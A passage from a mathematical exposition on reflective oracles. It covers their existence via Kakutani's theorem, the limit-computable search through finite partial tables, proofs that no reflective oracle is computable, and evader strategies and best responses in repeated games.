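To show that a fixed point exists, Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem in the form that Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. It has three conditions:

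- The space of candidates must be convex and compact. The average of two pairs of lists is another pair of lists, and a product of intervals is compact if convergence means that each entry converges separately.
- Each pair must have a set of revisions that is non-empty, closed and convex. Every revised entry is either a single number or free to take any value from 0 to 1.
- The map must have a closed graph. If a sequence of pairs converges, and a sequence of their revisions converges too, the limit of the revisions must be a revision of the limit.

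The third condition holds for eval because each revised entry is a continuous function of at most three old ones. For query, if eval(M) is above p in the limit, then it is above p from some point in the sequence on, so the revised answers are 1 from there on and converge to 1. If eval(M) equals p in the limit, any limit of the revised answers is permitted.

The theorem therefore depends on the oracle being allowed to randomise at the threshold. If ties had to receive the answer 0, the graph would not be closed, because the revised answer would stay at 1 as eval(M) fell towards p from above, but the answer at the limit would have to be 0. If ties could receive only 0 or 1, the set of revisions would not be convex. In both cases the self-contradicting program would have no fixed point.

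### Why the proof gives no procedure

Starting with a guess and revising it repeatedly may never reach a fixed point. For the self-contradicting program, suppose the guess is that the oracle answers 1 and the program outputs 1 with probability 0. The first revision changes the answer to 0, the second changes the program's probability to 1, the third changes the answer back to 1, and the fourth changes the probability back to 0, which restores the original guess. In general, no program can carry out even one revision, because that requires deciding whether two real numbers are exactly equal.

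Leike describes the proof as non-constructive and dependent on the axiom of choice. Wyeth and colleagues remark that, judging from the proof, the resulting probabilities might have fallen outside the arithmetical hierarchy. Kakutani's theorem also doesn't select among the fixed points, and many of them are unsuitable because a reflective oracle may complete a non-halting program in a way that encodes an arbitrarily uncomputable sequence.

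Fallenstein and colleagues give a method for finite sets of queries. Suppose there are n queries, and the programs they concern always halt and make at most B queries per run, all from the set. One can then construct a game with n(2B + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium yields reflective answers to the n queries, and apply any algorithm that finds equilibria.

Each query has a main player, whose probability of playing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1. For a query (M, p), playing 0 has payoff p, and playing 1 has an expected payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1, so the main player's probability satisfies the reflection conditions at an equilibrium. M may make the same query several times and receive independent answers, which a single player's move can't provide, so each main player also has B copies. Another B players each play a variant of matching pennies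 against one copy, with payoffs that force the copy to use the main player's probability at every equilibrium.

For example, let R be a program that asks twice whether R outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. It outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, R outputs 1 with probability 1 − a². Setting a to 0 or 1 leads to the usual contradiction, so 1 − a² must be 1/2, which gives a = 1/√2, or about 0.707. The game for this query has five players.

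The example also shows that a reflective oracle can need irrational probabilities, which a finite table of fractions can't contain, so a construction that builds the oracle from finite tables has to allow for rounding.

### Finite tables and the safety margin

Leike and colleagues number all queries q₁, q₂, q₃, ..., which a program can do. A *k-partial oracle* is a table that answers each of the first k queries with a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. There are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ such tables: 3 for k = 1, 25 for k = 2 and 729 for k = 3. Leike and colleagues state that there are exactly two 1-partial oracles, and Wyeth and colleagues repeat this, but there are three, because the definition allows the answers 0, 1/2 and 1. The proof works for any finite number, as long as the search can start from any of the three.

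To test a table, one runs programs with the table in place of the oracle. The test should count an output only if it would be at least as likely with the finished oracle. A run at level k therefore follows these rules, here in the version of Wyeth and colleagues:

- The run ends without output after k steps.
- It also ends without output if the program asks a query that is not in the table.
- If the program asks a query with entry v, it receives the answer 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and the answer 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ. Otherwise the run ends without output. A negative probability counts as 0.

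For example, with k = 5 and an entry of 1/2, the program receives each answer with probability 15/32, and the run ends with probability 1/16. Subtracting 2⁻ᵏ allows for rounding and later changes to the entry.

A table is *k-partially reflective* if it satisfies the reflection conditions for these runs. For each of its queries (T, x, p), the entry must be 1 if the run of T on x outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if the run outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. A program can check this in finite time, because a k-step run has only finitely many possible combinations of coin flips and oracle answers.

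Without the margin, the program R would make every table fail. Suppose R's query is in the level-5 table and R finishes within five steps. The entries closest to 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 are 22/32 and 23/32. With 22/32, R outputs 1 with probability 0.527, so the entry would have to be 1. With 23/32, R outputs 0 with probability 0.517, so the entry would have to be 0. Finer grids don't help, because 1/√2 is irrational. With a margin of 1/32, the run ends without output often enough that neither probability exceeds 1/2, and the entries 21/32, 22/32 and 23/32 all pass.

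### Extending and backtracking

A table at level k + 1 *extends* a table at level k if each entry they share differs by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. For example, an entry of 1/2 at level 1 can become 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 at level 2.

The search starts with a partially reflective table at level 1 and extends it one level at a time, requiring each extension to be partially reflective. If a table has no such extension, the search goes back one level and tries the next candidate there. If none remains, it goes back another level. Its current guess about the oracle is the deepest table it has reached.

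One table can extend several others. For example, the entry 1/4 at level 2 extends both 0 and 1/2 at level 1. Wyeth and colleagues therefore describe the tables as a directed acyclic graph, rather than as a tree as Leike and colleagues do, and note that the search never has to return to a table whose extensions it has exhausted.

### Why the search never runs out

The search would fail if every chain of extensions eventually reached a dead end. To rule this out, Leike and colleagues take a reflective oracle O, which exists by the fixed-point theorem, and round its first k answers to the nearest multiples of 2⁻ᵏ.

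Each of the resulting tables is partially reflective. Rounding changes an answer by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which is less than the margin, so each output is at least as likely with O as in the run with the table. If the run outputs 1 with probability above p, the program with O does too, so O must answer 1 with certainty, and rounding leaves that answer unchanged. The argument for output 0 is the same.

Each table also extends the previous one. The entries at levels k and k + 1 are within 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ and 2⁻ᵏ⁻² of the same answer, so they differ by at most 1.5 · 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. Since both are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, they differ by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. The rounded tables therefore form an infinite chain.

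Leike and colleagues present the search as a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist. The algorithm is explicit, but the guarantee that it never runs out of tables comes from the non-constructive theorem. The finite method based on Nash equilibria can supply this guarantee instead. For any n, we can modify every program to output 0 if it has run for n steps or asks a query beyond the n-th. The first n queries, now about the modified programs, meet the requirements of the finite method, so some equilibrium gives reflective answers to them. Rounding these answers to the grids of levels 1 to n gives a chain of n partially reflective tables. The earlier argument still applies because the modification never makes a 0 or a 1 less likely than it is in a run with a table. Such chains therefore exist for every length.

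This is enough for the search to settle. The search abandons a table only after exhausting all the partially reflective chains below it, so it never abandons a table with arbitrarily long chains below it. At least one of the finitely many tables at level 1 is such a table, since otherwise there would be a longest chain. The search reaches the first such table after finitely many failures and stays there. That table has finitely many extensions, and by the same reasoning one of them has arbitrarily long chains below it, so level 2 eventually settles too, and so on for every level. But no finite search can confirm that a level has settled, because the current table may still lead to a dead end far below.

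### Why the limit is reflective

In the settled chain, the entry for a given query changes by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ between levels k and k + 1. The changes after level k total at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᵏ⁻² + ⋯ = 2⁻ᵏ, so the entries converge. Let O be the oracle whose answers are these limits.

Suppose that T, run with O on input x, outputs 1 with probability above p. Then for some number of steps t, the probability that it outputs 1 within t steps is also above p. In t steps, T can ask only finitely many queries. From some level on, the tables contain all of these queries and the runs last at least t steps. As the level rises, the entries approach O's answers and the margin approaches 0, so the probability that the run outputs 1 eventually stays above p. Since the tables are partially reflective, the entry for (T, x, p) is then 1 at every later level, so its limit is 1. The second reflection condition follows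 in the same way.

O is therefore a reflective oracle, and the search's successive guesses converge to its answers. This proves the theorem of Leike and colleagues that some reflective oracle is limit-computable.

### The size of the margin

Leike and colleagues handle the last step slightly differently, arguing that the probability of each output never falls from one level to the next and so rises to its limit. The exact margin matters in this argument, but the paper subtracts 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ in its definition of a run and 2⁻ᵏ in its proof that the probabilities never fall.

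An entry can fall by 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ between levels k and k + 1. For the probability of the answer 1 not to fall as well, the margin must shrink by at least as much. The margin 2⁻ᵏ shrinks by exactly 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, but the margin 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ shrinks by only half of that. Consider an entry that is 1 at level 1 and 3/4 at level 2:

| Margin | Probability of answer 1 at level 1 | At level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻ᵏ | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 |
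| 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ | 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 | 3/4 − 1/8 = 5/8 |

So the probability can fall under the margin in the definition. This argument needs a margin of at least 2⁻ᵏ, because the entry might still lose a total of 2⁻ᵏ at later levels.

For the same reason, an entry at level k can differ from its limit by as much as 2⁻ᵏ. Leike and colleagues claim that it is within 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which does not follow. Wyeth and colleagues repeat this claim, but they use the margin 2⁻ᵏ in both the definition and the proof. This larger margin covers the true distance, so their proof is unaffected.

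The theorem holds with either margin. Rounding O's answers requires a margin of at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, and the argument about runs of t steps works for any margin that shrinks to 0.

### The self-contradicting program in the search

Suppose the self-contradicting program's query about itself is third in the list, and the program takes six steps to write its query, receive the answer and output the opposite. Suppose also that the search tries small values first. We look only at this query's entry.

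At levels 3, 4 and 5, the run ends before the program outputs anything, so the test doesn't restrict the entry. The search writes 0 at level 3 and keeps it through level 5.

At level 6, the program finishes. With an entry of v, it outputs 1 with probability 1 − v − 1/64 and 0 with probability v − 1/64. If v is below 31/64, the probability of outputting 1 exceeds 1/2, and the entry would have to be 1. If v is above 33/64, the probability of outputting 0 exceeds 1/2, and the entry would have to be 0. So only 31/64, 32/64 and 33/64 pass.

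An entry of 0 at level 3 can rise by at most 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 = 7/64 by level 6, so the search reaches a dead end. After trying the other possibilities at levels 4 and 5, it returns to level 3 and replaces the 0. The values 1/8 and 1/4 also fail, since they can reach at most 15/64 and 23/64. The value 3/8 survives because it can reach 31/64, through 7/16 and 15/32.

Once the program has time to finish, the test at level k accepts only values within 2⁻ᵏ of 1/2. The search continues with 63/128, 127/256 and so on, and the entry converges to 1/2, the value it must have in every reflective oracle. With the smaller margin of the 2016 definition, only 32/64 would pass at level 6, and the search would have to go back to an entry of 1/2 at level 3.

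A program that took a million steps to contradict itself could leave a wrong entry in place until level one million. If the program finished before its query entered the table, the wrong answer would never pass the test.

### Larger alphabets and a single cutoff

The 2016 search covers programs that output 0 or 1. It doesn't guarantee the single cutoff of a step oracle, because the test allows any entries for a program that never halts and so produces no output. With three or more possible outputs, the search must also make the symbols' cutoffs sum to 1.

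Wyeth and colleagues first extend the existence proof by having eval assign each program state a probability distribution over the symbols instead of a single number. If a program halts with the symbol β, its distribution gives β probability 1. If the output is invalid, any distribution is allowed. The other rules take averages, and an average of distributions is a distribution. The space of candidates is still convex and compact, so Kakutani's theorem applies. At a fixed point, the cutoffs are the probabilities in eval, so they sum to 1. If players have different sets of moves, eval assigns each program state one distribution for each set.

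They then strengthen the test in the search. A table now contains an entry for each symbol at each query, and the reflection conditions apply to each symbol. The table must also satisfy the following requirements for each program and input:

- For each symbol, the entries never rise as p rises, and at most one p in the table has an entry strictly between 0 and 1.
- The largest p with entry 1, added up over the symbols, comes to at most 1. A symbol with no such p counts as 0.
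- The smallest p with entry 0, added up over the symbols, comes to at least 1. A symbol with no such p counts as 1.

Suppose a program that should choose between rock, paper and scissors never halts. If a table answers 1 for all three symbols at p = 1/2, the largest values of p with answer 1 add up to at least 3/2, and the table fails. If it answers 0 for all three at p = 1/4, the smallest values of p with answer 0 add up to at most 3/4, and the table also fails. A table that answers 1 for all three at p = 1/4 and 0 for all three at p = 1/2 passes, and each cutoff lies between 1/4 and 1/2. As more values of p enter the table, these intervals shrink to points, and the two requirements on the sums force the cutoffs to add up to exactly 1.

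The restriction on fractional entries ensures that the oracle randomises at no more than one p for each symbol. At level k, an entry strictly between 0 and 1 is at least 2⁻ᵏ away from both. By any later level, its changes total less than 2⁻ᵏ, so it never reaches 0 or 1 at a finite level. Once some p has a fractional entry, that entry therefore stays fractional at every finite level, and no other p for the same symbol can acquire one. Since the entries never increase with p, this p is the cutoff. Its entry might still converge to 0 or 1, but any answer is acceptable at the cutoff.

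Rounding a reflective oracle gives tables that pass the stronger test, so the search again never runs out of tables. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every finite alphabet has a limit-computable reflective oracle. For two symbols, this gives a limit-computable step oracle.

### What becomes limit-computable

Anything a program can estimate with this oracle is limit-computable without it. For example, a program can approximate a completed probability by running the search for n stages, doing the binary search for the cutoff using the latest table, and repeating with a larger n.

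This applies to the optimal strategies of the previous section, so Leike and colleagues conclude that every computable multiplayer game has limit-computable strategies that are optimal against each other. These strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy remains optimal even after histories that would never occur if everyone followed their strategies.

The construction also applies to prediction. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by mixing all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the resulting predictions are in general only limit-computable. If the programs have a deterministic oracle, the best predictor for the larger class is again harder to compute than the oracle allows. A reflective oracle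 avoids this problem because the dominant mixture belongs to its own class. With the oracle that the search finds, the mixture's forecasts are limit-computable, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction.

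## Why neither the oracle nor the strategy class can be computable

The search in the previous section converges to a reflective oracle, but an observer can never tell when an entry is close to its final value. A better algorithm would not solve this problem, because no program can approximate the answers of any reflective oracle to a precision fixed in advance. A closely related argument shows that if a program can estimate a belief, some computable strategy lies outside every class that the belief covers.

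### Estimating the answer about oneself

Suppose a program could estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that some reflective oracle answers 1 to any given query. By the recursion theorem, there is then a program T that estimates this probability for the query "does T output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?" If the estimate is above 1/2, T outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1.

T never queries the oracle. It computes an estimate deterministically, so it gives one of its two outputs with certainty.

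- If T outputs 1, the reflection conditions force the oracle to answer 1. The estimate is then at least 2/3, so T outputs 0.
- If T outputs 0, the oracle must answer 0. The estimate is then at most 1/3, so T outputs 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the estimating program cannot exist. Leike and colleagues use this argument to prove a result about halting oracles and remark that a similar argument shows reflective oracles are not computable.

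The earlier self-contradicting program, which queries the oracle instead of calculating, causes no such trouble. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, that program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a, which equals 1/2 when a = 1/2, whereas T's output jumps straight from 1 to 0.

A program that can only query the oracle cannot reproduce this jump. It can estimate a by repeating a query and counting the answers, but the estimate is only very likely to be good, never certain. Suppose the program queries the oracle 101 times and outputs the opposite of the majority answer. The probability that it outputs 1 falls steeply near a = 1/2, but still continuously, and a = 1/2 is again a consistent answer.

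A program that flips coins cannot replace the oracle either. Suppose a program without an oracle could imitate one by answering 1 to each query with exactly the right probability. It would always halt, so its output probabilities would be estimable, and the estimates that T needs would exist.

### Ordinary programs are enough

A second proof uses only deterministic programs that never consult an oracle, and it shows more clearly where the difficulty lies.

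Let T_n be the program that runs the nth such program on input n, outputs the result if it is 0 or 1, and loops otherwise. When asked about T_n at p = 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 if T_n outputs 1 and 0 if T_n outputs 0. If T_n never outputs anything, any answer is allowed.

Suppose a program can estimate these answers to within 1/3. Let f(n) be 1 if the estimate for T_n is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Then f is computable and defined for every n, and f(n) equals the output of T_n whenever there is one. Let e be the number of a program that computes 1 − f(n). On input e, this program outputs 1 − f(e), so T_e does too. But f(e) equals the output of T_e, so f(e) = 1 − f(e), which is impossible because f(e) is 0 or 1.

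An algorithm can run any T_n that produces an output, wait for it to finish, and answer correctly, but the oracle must give some answer for every n. The oracle may answer anything about a looping program, but an algorithm cannot exploit this freedom because it cannot in general tell a looping program from a slow one.

For example, suppose f runs T_n for a million steps and returns 0 if T_n has not finished. Program e computes f(e) and outputs the opposite, which takes more than a million steps because it includes simulating T_e for a million steps. So f(e) is 0, and e later outputs 1. With a limit of a billion steps, the same construction gives a slower e.

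The original definition of Fallenstein and colleagues requires correct answers only about programs that halt with probability one, but even those answers cannot all be computed. Let M_n be a program that asks the oracle about T_n at p = 1/2 and repeats the answer. M_n always halts, even if T_n loops, because the oracle always answers. If T_n outputs 0 or 1, the oracle's answer about T_n is that number, so M_n outputs it with certainty, and the oracle must give the same answer about M_n. An algorithm that could estimate only the answers about halping programs could therefore estimate the answer about every M_n, and rounding those estimates would again give the impossible function f.

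### How much error the proofs tolerate

Any error bound below 1/2 would work in place of 1/3. The estimate would still be above 1/2 when the answer is certain to be 1 and below 1/2 when it is certain to be 0, and this is enough for both proofs. If an error of exactly 1/2 were allowed, the problem would be trivial, because 1/2 would be an acceptable estimate for every query.

Relaxing the oracle doesn't help either. Suppose it may give a wrong answer with probability up to 0.4, and has to meet this standard only when the program's probability of outputting 1 differs from p by more than 0.4. Whenever T_n outputs something, it does so with certainty, so its probability of outputting 1 is 0 or 1, which differs from p = 1/2 by 0.5. The oracle must therefore still give the correct answer with probability at least 0.6. Estimating the oracle's answer probabilities to within 0.05 is enough to identify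 the correct answer, so the same contradiction follows.

Any computable substitute is wrong about infinitely many of the T_n. If f were wrong for only finitely many n, we could build a list of corrections into its program and obtain a computable function with no errors, which is impossible.

The problem becomes solvable if running time is bounded. If each T_n either finished within a known number of steps or never finished, f could run it for that many steps and answer correctly. For a finite set of programs that consult the oracle within fixed bounds, the game described in the previous section yields exactly reflective answers, even if the programs contradict themselves. The obstacle is therefore unbounded running time, not self-reference or precision, so time-bounded oracles are a natural substitute to try.

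### The strategy that evades its own prediction

Suppose a class of estimable strategies for a game with two moves, heads and tails, has an estimable dominant mixture m, in which each strategy has some weight w > 0.

Let the *evader* be the following strategy. In round t, it estimates the probability that m assigns to its own next move being heads, to within 2⁻ᵗ⁻¹. It plays tails if the estimate is above 1/2 and heads otherwise. Possible ties rule out an exact comparison. Whatever the opponents do, m gives the move that the evader makes in round t a probability of at most

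1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ⁻¹ = (1/2)(1 + 2⁻ᵗ).

Multiplying these bounds shows that m assigns the evader's first t moves a probability of at most 2.39 × (1/2)ᵗ, because the product of all the factors 1 + 2⁻ᵗ is about 2.384.

The evader makes these moves with certainty, so if it belonged to the class with weight w, m would always have to give them a probability of at least w. This fails by round 12 for w = 1/1000, and at some round for every other positive w. The evader is therefore outside the class, although it is computable. The weaker grain of truth property, which only forbids giving probability zero to something that can happen, also fails, because m gives the evader's infinite sequence of moves probability zero.

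A class of strategies can contain every computable strategy or have an estimable dominant mixture, but not both. If a program can list estimable strategies, weights such as 2⁻ⁱ give an estimable mixture of them, and the evader of that mixture is missing from the list. If we add the mixture and its evader, the longer list has a new mixture, whose evader is also missing.

Hilary Putnam used this argument in 1963, before the work on reflective oracles, against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes the conflict as one between two computability demands on a universal predictor. It presents Solomonoff's theory as an attempt to meet both, and generalises Putnam's argument to show that the attempt fails. A computable approximation to Solomonoff's mixture does not resolve the conflict, since *A Dilemma for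 Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that none behaves like the mixture in the long run. Brand and Dowe (2016), in *The IMP game*, quote Solomonoff calling incomputability and completeness, the ability to eventually find any regularity there is, "complementary properties".

Brand and Dowe also trace the history of the evader. Michael Scriven described a contest between a predictor and an avoider to argue that humans are unpredictable by nature. Lewis and Richardson refuted his argument with a proof that implicitly relies on the halting problem. Dowe later restated the contest in terms of Turing machines, and Solomonoff independently arrived at much the same idea. Dowe calls the sequence that always reverses the best available prediction the "red herring sequence".

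### Two predictors at matching pennies

A rational player in matching pennies has a reason to play the evader. Suppose the first player, who wins if the sides match, cares only about the current round. He predicts the second player with an estimable mixture and plays the side he thinks she is more likely to play. If she knows this, her best reply is the evader, which wins every round.

She doesn't need to know it. Suppose she also cares only about the current round, predicts him with an estimable mixture of her own, and plays the side she thinks he is less likely to play. In round t, both players estimate their predicted probabilities to within 2⁻ᵗ⁻¹, so each player's choice has an expected payoff within 2⁻ᵗ of the best. Both strategies are computable and deterministic.

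If a player loses round t, the opponent has made a move to which the player's belief gave a probability of at most 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ⁻¹. If the belief gives the opponent's strategy a weight of w, this can happen at most log₂(2.39/w) times, which is 11 times for w = 1/1000. If both players gave the other's strategy a weight of 1/1000, they could lose at most 22 rounds between them, but one of them must lose round 23. Any positive weights lead to a similar contradiction, so at least one player's belief contains no grain of truth. This is a computable case of the conflict between prediction and optimisation that Nachbar identified.

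### Exact ties in the oracle's class

A reflective oracle's class contains every computable strategy, so its dominant mixture cannot be estimable without the oracle. The mixture is estimable with the oracle, which suggests building an evader inside the class. After each history, the evader queries the oracle on whether the mixture's probability of heads exceeds 1/2, then plays tails if the answer is 1 and heads if it is 0. The evader is a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class, and the mixture must dominate it with some weight w.

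The two facts are compatible only if the mixture nearly always gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. We can see this from the ratio of the probability that the mixture gives the evader's moves so far to the probability that the evader gives them. The ratio starts at 1 and, by dominance, never falls below w.

- In a round where the mixture gives heads a probability other than 1/2, the evader makes the less likely move with certainty, and the ratio falls by more than half.
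- In a round where the probability is exactly 1/2, the evader's move depends on the oracle's random answer. The ratio may rise or fall, but its expected value doesn't rise.

Let N be the number of unequal rounds so far. The ratio multiplied by 2ᴺ then has an expected value of at most 1. Since the ratio is at least w, the expected value of 2ᴺ is at most 1/w, and the expected value of N is at most log₂(1/w). For w = 1/1000, the mixture's prediction differs from 1/2 in fewer than ten rounds on average, however long the game lasts, and in all other rounds the evader in effect tosses a coin.

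A computable estimate of a number that equals 1/2 falls on the same side of 1/2 every time, so an opponent can calculate which side. The reflective oracle's answer in this case varies from one call to the next, and no other program that uses the oracle can predict it. If the reflective oracle is limit-computable, an opponent with a halting oracle could estimate the mixture deterministically and evade it in every round, but such an opponent is outside the strategy class.

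Foster and Young's impossibility result depends on perturbed payoffs that rule out exact ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it cannot include perturbations by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the mixture includes programs that sometimes fail to halt. Because the oracle determines how these programs are completed, it can shift the mixture enough to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal.

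### Finite automata and bounded recall

Much of the economic literature on limited rationality uses only the strategies that finite automata can play, a far smaller class than the computable strategies. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the opponent's move determines its next state. Tit for tat needs two states, one for each move the opponent may have made last.

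Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, start from the fact that every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton. If the opponent has k states, a player's best move depends only on which of those states the opponent is in. Against tit for tat, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier and a discount factor of 0.9, the best response is to cooperate forever, which takes a single state. This is worth 7.5, compared with 5.26 for alternating between defection and cooperation and 3.25 for defecting forever.

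Zame and Nachbar point out that there may be no automaton that can find the best response, because an automaton has a fixed memory, while the opponents it would have to analyse can be arbitrarily large. Choosing well among automata takes something more powerful than an automaton, so the class is not what they call "closed".

Uncertainty about the opponent makes this worse. A program can list all automata, so a mixture of them with weights such as 2⁻ⁱ is estimable, and its evader is a computable strategy that no automaton can play. In matching pennies, a short-sighted player whose opponent predicts with this mixture would want to play the evader.

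Small classes are more useful where players' interests coincide. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) studies two-player games in which one outcome is better for both players than every other. The players repeat the game many times, and each assigns a small positive probability to the other following some fixed strategy with bounded recall, which depends only on a limited number of recent moves. Such an opponent cannot punish a player forever for an old move. The paper shows that the repeated game then has equilibria without randomisation, all with payoffs close to those of the best outcome.

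Anderlini and Sabourian (1997), in *Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games*, allow any number of players and all computable strategies, and add small computable mistakes, or "trembles". If the trembles cover enough strategies, only one vector of equilibrium payoffs remains. Nobody gains by being unpredictable in these games, so the conflict that produces the evader does not arise.

### A computable opponent with no computable best response

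A Turing machine can always find an automaton's best response to another automaton, so Zame and Nachbar asked whether the class of computable strategies is closed where the class of automata is not. They show that the computable strategies aren't closed either, because in a large class of discounted repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response.

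The programs T_n give a simple example for the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 1/3. In the payoff table used earlier, the other player's cooperation is worth 3/4 to a player and the player's own defection is worth 1/4, and the two amounts simply add up. The opponent interprets the player's move in round 2n − 1 as a guess about T_n, with cooperation meaning that T_n outputs 1 and defection that it outputs 0. The opponent follows two rules:

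- In even rounds, it copies the player's move from the round before.
- In odd rounds, it cooperates until it discovers a wrong guess, and after that it defects in every odd round. To check the guesses before round 2t + 1, it runs each of T_1, …, T_t for t steps.

Cooperating in an odd round immediately lowers the player's payoff by 1/4, but it makes the opponent cooperate in the next round, which is worth 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 after discounting. The loss and gain cancel, so neither guess is better in itself. In even rounds the player's move has no influence on the opponent, so the player should defect. A guess lowers the player's total payoff only if it is wrong, and then by a positive amount however late the opponent discovers it. A best response therefore guesses correctly about every T_n that outputs 0 or 1.

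A best response guesses 0 or 1 for every n, and its guess matches the output of T_n whenever there is one. No program can compute such a function. Randomising doesn't help, because a best response must still guess correctly with probability 1 whenever T_n has an output, so rounding its probabilities would again give such a function. A player with a reflective oracle can play a best response by asking the oracle about T_n at p = 1/2 and playing the answer. If T_n never outputs anything, neither guess is wrong.

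Unlike the oracle's uncomputability, this result depends on requiring the player's strategy to be exactly optimal. A player who runs each T_n for ten steps and then guesses arbitrarily loses less than a ten-billionth, because the opponent discovers the remaining errors only after round 22. Any known computable opponent also has a nearly optimal computable reply. But a player who does not know the opponent must start with a belief about it, and no estimable belief covers all computable opponents.

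### Learners who try to copy or evade each other

Brand and Dowe turned matching pennies into a contest between classes of strategies. A copier and an evader each produce a bit in each of infinitely many rounds, and the copier wins the rounds in which the bits match. Both see only the record of who won each past round. A strategy is a set of such records, and the player outputs 1 if the current record is in the set and 0 otherwise. The payoff is the long-run fraction of rounds won. If that fraction doesn't converge, the payoff is the average of its lower and upper limits. The players may draw their sets at random from any distribution, even an uncomputable one.

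If both players must use decidable sets, the game has no Nash equilibrium. Suppose the evader draws its set from some distribution, and list the decidable sets as L₀, L₁, L₂, and so on. Some finite part of the list contains the evader's set with probability at least 99%. No program can produce the whole list, but a programmer can build a finite part of it into the copier's program. The copier plays according to L₀ until it loses a round, then according to L₁ until it loses again, and so on. Once it reaches the evader's set, it wins every later round. By playing the opposite bits, the evader can do the same against any distribution the copier might use. In an equilibrium, each player would therefore receive nearly the whole payoff, which is impossible because the two payoffs add up to 1.

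The proof still works if both players have a halting oracle, or an oracle for any higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Fallenstein and colleagues made a similar point earlier about matching pennies between programs that know each other's source code. A machine with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program, but it cannot in general predict another machine with the same oracle. Giving both players more computing power doesn't solve this problem, but a reflective oracle gives them an equilibrium because its answers at a tie are random.

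Brand and Dowe found that the outcome changes if a strategy may be any Σ₁ set. A player then outputs 1 by halting and 0 by running forever. After d losses, the copier runs program d. If the evader uses program x, the copier loses at most x rounds and then matches the evader in every later one. The evader cannot use the same method to avoid a match, because it would have to halt exactly when some other program does not. This class avoids the diagonal argument by leaving out the strategy that does the opposite. These strategies could not be used in a real game, though, because no one could ever be sure that a player who has not yet halted has chosen 0.

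The same convention helps a learner in another version of the game, where the opponent plays a fixed sequence in which a bit is 1 if a certain program never halts. The learner can't compute these bits, but it can choose its move with a computation that halts exactly when at least k programs in some group halt. The next record shows whether that computation halted. With seven programs, the learner can find how many halt by binary search in three such rounds. It then runs all seven until that many have stopped, and knows that the others never will. In general, sacrificing m rounds determines 2ᵐ − 1 bits, so the fraction of rounds sacrificed tends to zero as the groups grow.

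The learner must already know a few of the opponent's bits to work out its own past moves from a record of wins and losses, so it guesses those bits and tries again if the guess fails. Brand and Dowe conclude that a probabilistic Turing machine can learn any Π₁ set with probability one. The learner gets its information about halting from the record, and only a referee that can recognise when a program never halts could keep that record.

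A program that has to approximate a Π₁ set without such feedback can do as badly as possible. Brand and Dowe prove that there is a Π₁ set that differs from every Σ₁ set almost everywhere, infinitely often, meaning that for any ordering of the items, the fraction of disagreements comes arbitrarily close to 1 on arbitrarily long initial stretches of the list.

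## How far above the computable reflective oracles lie

No reflective oracle is computable, but at least one is limit-computable, because the search through finite tables converges to one. Each reflective oracle defines a class of measures, the completions of all programs that can query it. Wyeth and colleagues prove that this class contains all estimable measures and that, if the oracle is limit-computable, every measure in the class has limit-computable conditional probabilities.

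The lower bound needs only one program for each estimable measure ν, and the same program works with every oracle. After a history x, the program estimates ν(xa)/ν(x) for each symbol a and samples the next symbol accordingly. If ν(x) is 0, the program may run forever and the oracle completes it arbitrarily, but this affects only histories that already have probability zero.

The evaders in the previous section show that neither bound is exact. The dominant mixture is in the class but is not estimable. If the oracle is limit-computable, then the opponent that uses a halting oracle to evade the mixture is also limit-computable, but it is outside the class.

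### Oracles above every level

The upper bound requires a limit-computable oracle. Most reflective oracles are not limit-computable, which follows from a second part of the existence theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues. For any oracle and any set of queries, there is another oracle that satisfies the reflection conditions on those queries and agrees with the original on all others.

Let L be a program that loops on every input. Fix the answers about L so that its cutoff on input n is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. Then apply the theorem to all queries about other programs. The result is a reflective oracle because L never outputs anything, so no answer about L can violate the conditions. Asking this oracle about L on input n at p = 1/2 reveals whether program n halts.

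The same construction works for any set of whole numbers, including sets outside the arithmetical hierarchy, so no level of the hierarchy contains all reflective oracles. It also gives uncountably many reflective oracles, but only countably many reflective oracles are limit-computable, since each of those needs a program that converges to it.

### What the halting corollary rules out

The oracle built around L seems to contradict a corollary that Leike and colleagues title "Reflective Oracles are not Halting Oracles". According to the corollary, there is no program T such that, for every program m and every reflective oracle O, T with access to O outputs 1 on input m with probability above 1/2 if m halts and below 1/2 if it doesn't.

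Taken literally, the corollary is false, because T can run m and output 1 if m halts. If m runs forever, so does T, which then outputs 1 with probability 0. The corollary also needs T to halt with probability one, and the proof uses this condition without stating it.

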